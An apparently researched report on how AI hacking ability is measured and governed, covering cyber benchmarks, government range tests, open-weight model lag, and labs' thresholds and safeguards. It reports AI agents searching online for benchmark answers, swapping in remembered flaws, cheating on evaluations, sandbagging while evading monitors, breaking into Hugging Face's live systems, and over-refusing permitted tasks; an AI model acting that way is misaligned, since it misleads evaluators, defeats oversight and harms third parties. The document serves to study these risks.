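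OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with a token limit and no time limit. The Chinese developer Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's speed, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two companies' ExploitGym results are therefore not comparable.

Some failures have little to do with skill, but testers who read only the final score might mistake them for a lack of ability. In Wang and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even though OpenAI had switched off its filters. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6, and the newer model's transcripts show that it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unusable.

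Scores can also be too high, for instance when the model already knows the answer. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the model's score. Its internal version of ExploitBench avoids them by using flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. noze reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the internal version. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the new flaws may be harder. OpenAI also describes the new results as rates of running code, which may not follow the same best-of-five rule.

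An agent with internet access can also look for answers during the test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got online and searched for ExploitGym solutions. The benchmark's revised version, which has 869 tasks, keeps the test environment offline.

Looking up the answers is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures reward hacking in programming by changing existing tasks so that the written instructions contradict the automatic tests that decide success. An agent can then pass only by taking a shortcut that violates the instructions, so the pass rate serves as a "cheating rate".

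Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test. An agent that ignores the assigned flaw and finds a better one has failed the task, but it has also shown skill. Automatic checks may miss the switch. OpenAI found that the public checker for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser components, could not reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered. OpenAI added another AI agent to examine the runs and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

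A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor its work, and not only about the task. With hacking scores, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its hacking tests, and it can't have done so on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%. But a surprisingly low score from a future model would be harder to trust.

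Finally, some tasks can't be solved. ExploitGym uses real flaws, and some real flaws only let an attacker crash a program. Wang and colleagues don't have a known solution for every task, so they can't say exactly which ones are impossible. They estimated by email that 60 to 70% are solvable with the usual defences off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. If that is right, a model that scores 42% under those conditions has solved between 60% and 70% of the solvable tasks.

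Past failures give another rough ceiling on the score. Before July 2026, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. If all 198 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 700 out of 898, or 78%. The ceiling is higher if some of them are only very hard. But if at most 70% of the tasks are solvable, as estimated, then at least about 270 should have remained unsolved. Either that estimate is too low or some of the recorded solutions did not use the assigned flaw.

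### When a test gets too easy

A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores can no longer be used to rank them. This happened to AISI's collection of shorter tasks in the spring of 2026. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even with the budget held to 2.5 million tokens. If a model's success rate doesn't fall to the chosen level even on the longest tasks, testers can't locate its time horizon. AISI could still calculate a figure, but with a very wide margin of error at the upper end.

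Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in mid-May 2026, and by early September OpenAI was reporting a full score on it. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag collection and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench because its models had saturated them.

A saturated test can still be useful for measuring weaker models. AISI used 70 of its shorter tasks to estimate how many months the best openly published models lag behind the leading closed ones. That comparison needs old results on the same tasks, which a new test would not have.

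Testers can make a benchmark difficult again by replacing old flaws with recent ones, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. Testers must replace the new set too once its flaws appear in training data, and each replacement makes it harder to compare models over time. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, instead uses 19 programs that its developers wrote privately. Models can't memorize these programs while they stay private, but real attackers would not face them.

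UK AISI plans to add defenses to its next ranges: active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and responses to attacks in progress. On the existing ranges, a clumsy attack can earn as many steps as a stealthy one. With defenses in place, one careless early action could end the run. Scores will probably fall at first, and testers will have to avoid mistaking the drop for a loss of ability.

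Longer tests also make the human comparison harder. Timing even five experts on The Last Ones, at about 20 hours each, would take 100 hours of skilled work, and a range that takes a team several weeks would require far more. AISI already has the fewest human timings for its longest tasks, the ones it most needs to measure the newest models.

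## What the results show about ability

According to UK AISI, the best AI models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners in the spring of 2024. No model completed any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which usually require ten or more years of security experience, before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

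OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level averages as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's first published figure for Mythos Preview was more than four points higher. That difference is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish which of the two was better. Both scored well above the models that came just before them.

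### Attacks on whole networks

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, tests whether a model can carry an attack through 32 steps. Every model in this table had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Results published | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
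| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2, later 3 | About 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| The most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

The average for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The July figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model. By then, four publicly released models from other developers had also completed the range.

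Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but it once took over the whole network. That success shows that the model has every skill this attack requires, even though it usually fails to combine them. The token budget matters too, since no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI points out that this was the same model at a later stage of development, so ability can jump without a new product. A government test of an early version may therefore be out of date by the time customers get the model.

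### The pace of progress

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend line, even with the shorter doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on the six longest tasks. It solved five on every attempt under the usual token limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit.

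Other measurements also show rapid growth. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for ordinary software work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. For hacking tasks, The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up in recent years, as AISI also found.

The exact doubling time is less certain, because it depends on how many tokens testers let the models use. AISI puts the 80% time horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Low token limits hide progress because longer tasks need more tokens and get cut off first, and because newer models make better use of a high limit than older ones do.

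For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. At that rate, a horizon with the published doubling time of 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because AISI did not fit the 60% and 4.7-month figures to the same set of models. But a government that plans around 4.7 months may be expecting slower progress than a well-funded attacker would see.

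Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test collection, and average scores hide these declines. AISI's collections in that study cover several subjects besides hacking, and AISI hasn't yet published the details. Still, a defender can't assume that a new model with a higher average score will be better at every kind of attack.

### The models of late 2026

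Anthropic's next models brought smaller gains. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's cyber tests. The company says Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, on almost all of them.

The clearest jump of the second half of the year came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. It scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, though probably partly from memory. On OpenAI's internal version with newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze, so Astra's lead over the older model is real. During the same test, Astra found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

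Astra also scored higher than Sol on two other tests. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. On SRE-Bench, whose private programs neither model could have memorised, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and Sol 55.9%.

A third test concerns the software that keeps agents contained. OpenAI collected 22 challenges based on the kinds of components its own internal systems use, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten, while Sol, the earlier model, succeeded on one. OpenAI says it does not rely on any of these components alone, because further layers of isolation surround them.

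The most striking results came from searches that OpenAI's experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a problem. It broke into a test build of a widely used browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the public release. It took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in an operating system with added protections against attack, and to use one of them to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

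Irregular tested Astra on a much larger set of real products and got more mixed results. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI reports that Astra successfully attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two testers used different targets and have no shared definition of "hardened". In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited a browser flaw while one of the browser's main layers of protection was off, and Irregular says a complete attack would also have had to get through that layer. OpenAI's two successes show that Astra can sometimes defeat strong protections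 if it has enough time and computing power. Irregular's results are a better guide to how often Astra succeeds. Astra failed 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges.

OpenAI says its published ExploitBench results reflect the special access it gives to approved defenders, not the ordinary product.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 10 November 2026 and reported that it was better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). There is less independent evidence about the newest models. AISI's blog posts from August to late October covered agents' behaviour, test security and evaluation tools, and none announced new measurements of hacking ability. Its list of posts up to 26 October included no cyber results for Google's Gemini 4 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The July results are still the most useful comparison between developers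 by an outside government tester.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence for each claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The evidence of a jump in ability is strong for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval was three to 13 months, and even three months would be a jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

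The index also helps explain why some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's ability. Several early comparisons put the model level with GPT-5.5. Those comparisons often used an earlier version, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the one Anthropic's partners were using. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because the best models had already saturated every suitable benchmark Epoch AI could find. Epoch AI instead counted serious vulnerabilities in public records for 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model through its access programme, Project Glasswing. An older model might have found many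 of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

Some of Anthropic's partners were impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new class of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. These accounts show that the models are useful but give little indication of how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models.

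Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. The result fits that explanation, but curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result is weaker evidence about neglected software, where a better search could still find many flaws.

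AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. This weakens the claim that only the largest models can understand such flaws. But recognising a flaw is easier when the model is shown the right piece of code than when it has to find the flaw itself. A fair test would give the small models and Mythos Preview the same large program and the same budget.

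The security company XBOW came closer to such a comparison. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview was more effective per token, but XBOW found that running an agent based on GPT-5.5 for longer was often cheaper, with equal or better results.

The two skills can also develop separately. SecurityWeek reports that on Anthropic's own test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Mythos 5 but was well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If that choice caused the gap, a lab can give defenders much of the benefit of a model that is good at finding flaws without making it equally good at exploiting them. But skill at exploitation also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real,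 so people waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this, along with better judgement about which flaws are serious, may be the main practical advantage of Mythos Preview for defenders.

### How far behind open models are

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on computers it controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor or withdraw private copies. The gap in ability between closed and open-weight models therefore affects how long a lab can keep a dangerous ability from attackers by restricting access.

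In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few ranges to test on.

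Three months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. Its index ranked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as the best open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI used a different mix of tests, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap had grown. AISI had also warned that its own estimate didn't show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

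Kimi K3 shows why a single estimate of how many months a model is behind the leading ones can mislead. UK AISI and CAISI tested it shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. It once completed The Last Ones, a long attack on a weak network, which no model had done before that April. On ExploitBench it scored 32% by earning credit for the early stages, but it did not reach the final stage, running its own code, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading models reached that stage on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 was thus only a few months behind in carrying out a long network attack, but further behind in the skill that matters most against well-protected software.

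Suppose a lab lets only approved defenders use a new model, and an open model matches it seven months later. For up to seven months, defenders have an ability that few attackers can get. After that, the restriction still keeps attackers from using the lab's model, but they can use an open one that is just as capable. AISI therefore describes the gap as preparation time.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. This is persuasive as a long-term forecast, but calling the debate moot undervalues the delay before open-weight models catch up. Six months is enough time to repair many flaws if defenders use it, and Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench suggest that the delay may be longer for the most serious abilities.

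Fixing a security flaw in public can alert attackers to it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an openly available model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

Open models also cost attackers less to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on The Last Ones. Repeated attempts could make up for much of the difference if it fails only some of the time, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

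The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and the model refused none of them. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

### From test scores to real attacks

UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The Last Ones has no defenders, and its designers built in a route to full control. A real network may have no such route, or one that is much harder to find.

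However, many real targets are weakly defended, as the victims in the Amazon case were. Because AISI's ranges have no defenders, their results are a better guide to attacks on organisations like these than to attacks on a bank with staff watching its network all night.

Scores can also mislead because agents cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a shortcut exists only because of how testers built the exercise, using it doesn't show that the agent can carry out real attacks.

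Some critics doubted Anthropic's account from the beginning. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but thought the model "smells overhyped". The sceptic objected that outsiders could not test the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it. Both objections were reasonable when only Anthropic's evidence was available. Tests by AISI and XBOW have since partly answered the first. OpenAI did not allow expert ideas in its searches with Astra, which addresses the concern about human help, though for a different company's model.

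Others accept the results but disagree about their importance. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responds to criticism that his explainer video was too alarmist. He is "50/50" on whether people have overstated the model's abilities, and objects that critics rely on benchmarks that aren't designed to measure what matters. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos was on trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but thinks it crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening. A model can be on trend and still be the first able to do something dangerous, so the dispute over the trend matters less to defenders than it may seem.

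Sceptics have also pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on many tests, and no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But the public could use GPT-5.5 only with its safeguards on, whereas testers had switched them off. Epoch AI also found that the version of Mythos Preview that partners had was much better at building exploits than GPT-5.5. We therefore can't infer from GPT-5.5's release what would happen if attackers had a model like Mythos Preview without restrictions.

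Tests on real systems avoid some of these difficulties. A US official said Mythos found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised exercise (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Astra's zero-days are stronger evidence, because Irregular and OpenAI confirmed working exploits against current products. The most direct evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had meant to test them there.

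The largest gap in the evidence is still how well agents perform against active defenders. The closest published measurement is Irregular's set of short tasks testing evasion, a skill an agent would need on a network where people are watching. From Sol to Astra, the average score on these tasks rose only from 51% to 52%, while the average for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%.

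Poor judgement could also get an agent detected. The Decoder reports that XBOW rated Mythos Preview excellent at several kinds of detection but only "mediocre" at deciding whether a command was safe to run. An agent that misjudges the effects of its actions could crash a server or set off an alarm. This would have mattered little in AISI's ranges, but on a defended network it might end the attack, unless a skilled person supervised the agent, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did.

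## How results decide release and safeguards

A lab has to turn its test results into a decision about who may use a model and with what restrictions. The usual tool is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the lab defines in advance and at which it must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in order:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on any new model that might plausibly reach a threshold. For each test it chooses beforehand an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have got there.
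2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protections work.
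4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, further checks or different terms.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hack that ruined one company would fall far below that threshold, but OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms.

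Labs consider the scores, but the scores alone don't settle the decision. In the Astra system card, OpenAI gives indicative thresholds for several biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. It mentions no thresholds when describing the cyber tests, so outsiders can't check the cyber classification by comparing a score with a threshold.

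### What the thresholds say

OpenAI has two capability levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

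A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outside customers get it, and safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before OpenAI uses it widely in-house. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

The definitions leave a lot to judgement. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how "reasonably hardened" differs from "hardened", and that difference is a large part of what separates High from Critical.

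Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many attackers would use the model and what they would achieve with it, and no hacking test measures either. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before a model reaches a level, and that it explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable as part of its assessments. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

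Anthropic took a looser approach, setting no formal threshold for hacking in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something to investigate with experts, and said it might use tiered access or phased release for models with that ability. This let Anthropic decide case by case, but gave outsiders no clear standard to hold it to. At all three companies, the company's own leaders and committees make the final decision.

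### Why OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in cybersecurity, even without safeguards. By December it was planning as though every new model might reach the level it calls High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Astra became its first Critical model seven months later.

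OpenAI reached that classification in two stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It tightened its controls on that basis. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. It cited Astra's benchmark scores, its zero-days and the expert-supervised attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

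This evidence only partly fits the definition. Two hardened targets may not count as "many", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. But it found that Astra could use zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let someone who hadn't logged in read and change any data in a widely used database system. The second condition seems to fit better, because Astra received a goal in the searches and worked out the attack itself. OpenAI doesn't say which condition it relied on, though its plain-language summary follows the first.

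OpenAI took the more cautious reading of Astra's results, though a company that wanted to avoid it could have argued that Astra was still only High. OpenAI's choice seems right, since its framework treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning, it still described that update as future work. It had paused some training for two weeks after the July incident at Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale training continued.

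The slowdown was expensive but not a complete halt. Whether it broke the rule depends on whether OpenAI had by then specified a standard for Critical safeguards. Its published account describes the particular protections it put on Astra, which is not quite the same as a standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of business customers, including some in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Ordinary subscribers and developers were due to get access within days. According to Fortune (2026), their version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks".

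OpenAI published figures that show how much this removes. It gave the models security tasks under standard access and again under Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders, and measured how many tasks they completed:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, approved | Astra, standard | Astra, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
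| Simulating an attack with the owner's permission | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is far better than Sol at writing exploits, yet an ordinary customer gets slightly less help with this from Astra than from Sol. Approved defenders also face limits. With their level of access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test covering a wider range of advanced hacking.

These results show what people get when they ask openly, not what a determined attacker could get by disguising the request. OpenAI relies on several further layers of protection against such attackers.

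### How the safeguards work, and how often they fail

The first layer is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round that training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favour because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Attackers who write new prompts for Astra may succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

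Classifiers then check what passes between the user and the model. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on hacking and sends them to a slower model, which reasons about the content and blocks whatever breaks OpenAI's rules. An activation classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text. If that activity suggests harmful output is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check clears it.

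Layers like these can greatly reduce the risk if they fail independently. For example, if 8.5% of jailbreaks get past the model and a classifier catches nine in ten of those, fewer than one in a hundred succeed. But if a disguise that gets a request past the model also tends to get it past the classifier, the second layer adds much less. OpenAI says it trains the two separately for biology so that they don't share weaknesses.

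OpenAI tests the classifiers on deliberately difficult examples, many of them borderline, so the error rates don't measure how often the system fails in everyday use. OpenAI describes the reasoning model's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI's threat model includes a user who splits an attack into steps that are each permissible and spreads them over several sessions, accounts or products. Account checks are meant to catch this. When an account shows a suspicious pattern, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, automated systems and sometimes people review it. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. It can also switch a risky account to a stricter version of Astra's refusal rules, which block most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

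The last layer, a misalignment monitor, guards against Astra itself. It checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is doing something the user didn't ask for, such as copying sensitive data. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step beforehand, so harm can occur before it reacts, as OpenAI acknowledges. On some of the connections developers use, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work.

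This monitor's performance depends partly on whether the model's written reasoning is reliable. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack at first, but it caught substantially fewer once Astra had information about the monitor. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every successful attack. The monitor OpenAI uses for customers reads both.

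Monitoring is much worse at catching deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to hide such underperformance on programming tasks, the first stage of the internal production monitor detected only 2.1% of cases.

OpenAI also had the whole system tested for jailbreaks. One part of its automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip, or nearly 23 years. Known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new ones that got the system to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

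I would give more weight to the internal finding than to the outside companies' failure to find anything. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the detailed safeguard policies, while the outside testers could see only which stage had blocked them. A well-funded attacker might need more time than OpenAI did to find a new jailbreak, but these results give no reason to think that none remain.

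The interruptions to legitimate work that OpenAI warned of can also affect long-running tasks and those with no obvious connection to security. Before Astra's release, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models across the industry.

### The rating reaches everyday models

On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are Critical.

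The change in Sol's rating matters more than the new Astra's because Sol is meant for everyday use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work". In September, OpenAI could treat a Critical model as an exception and introduce it slowly. By November, the rating applied to Sol, so the safeguards had to separate a small number of attackers from a much larger and more varied group of customers, where even a low rate of false alarms interrupts many people.

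OpenAI has also started to divide its models' most sensitive abilities between products. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security research and offered through Daybreak.

### Anthropic's route from Mythos to Fable

Anthropic faced the same problem in April 2026, five months before Astra's release. It decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

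If the classifier mistakes a student's homework for an attack, sending the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it means the student still gets an answer, though a less capable one. Anthropic can therefore make the classifier more suspicious with less harm to legitimate users. If the request is malicious, the attacker gets no more than the weaker model can provide, and that model still has its own safeguards. But rerouting doesn't make attacks easier to recognise, so a disguised request that the classifier misses still reaches the stronger model.

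Anthropic restricted all of Mythos Preview, so people with no interest in security went without its other abilities for about two months. OpenAI soon offered Astra widely and withheld mainly its hacking abilities. OpenAI's approach gives the public more, but depends on the safeguards working from the first day. Anthropic's approach gave its partners time to repair flaws before anyone outside the programme could try to get past the safeguards on a model of that class.

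### Government influence on releases

The American government has influenced some of these decisions too. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

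In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description is reasonable, because a company that has seen a competitor lose two products for more than two weeks has a strong incentive to agree to a "voluntary" request. But a licensing law would normally state what a developer must show before release. An order aimed at one company doesn't have to include such requirements, so other developers may learn little from it about which abilities will lead the government to intervene.

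Other rules take effect through the labs' own documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines the cyber risk as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That definition is broader than the Critical threshold and closer to the worry about unskilled attackers. But the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so OpenAI's own definitions still shape how it applies the law's definitions.

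### Labs as their own judges

Labs write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High safeguards "super vague". It argued that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous ability, so the phrase doesn't specify what a High model in particular needs.

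For example, when OpenAI released Astra, it said that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is almost the same wording as the framework's. It did not say what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. OpenAI keeps the full Safeguards Report private because some of the details would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details of the defences, but OpenAI could still publish the failure rate it was prepared to accept.

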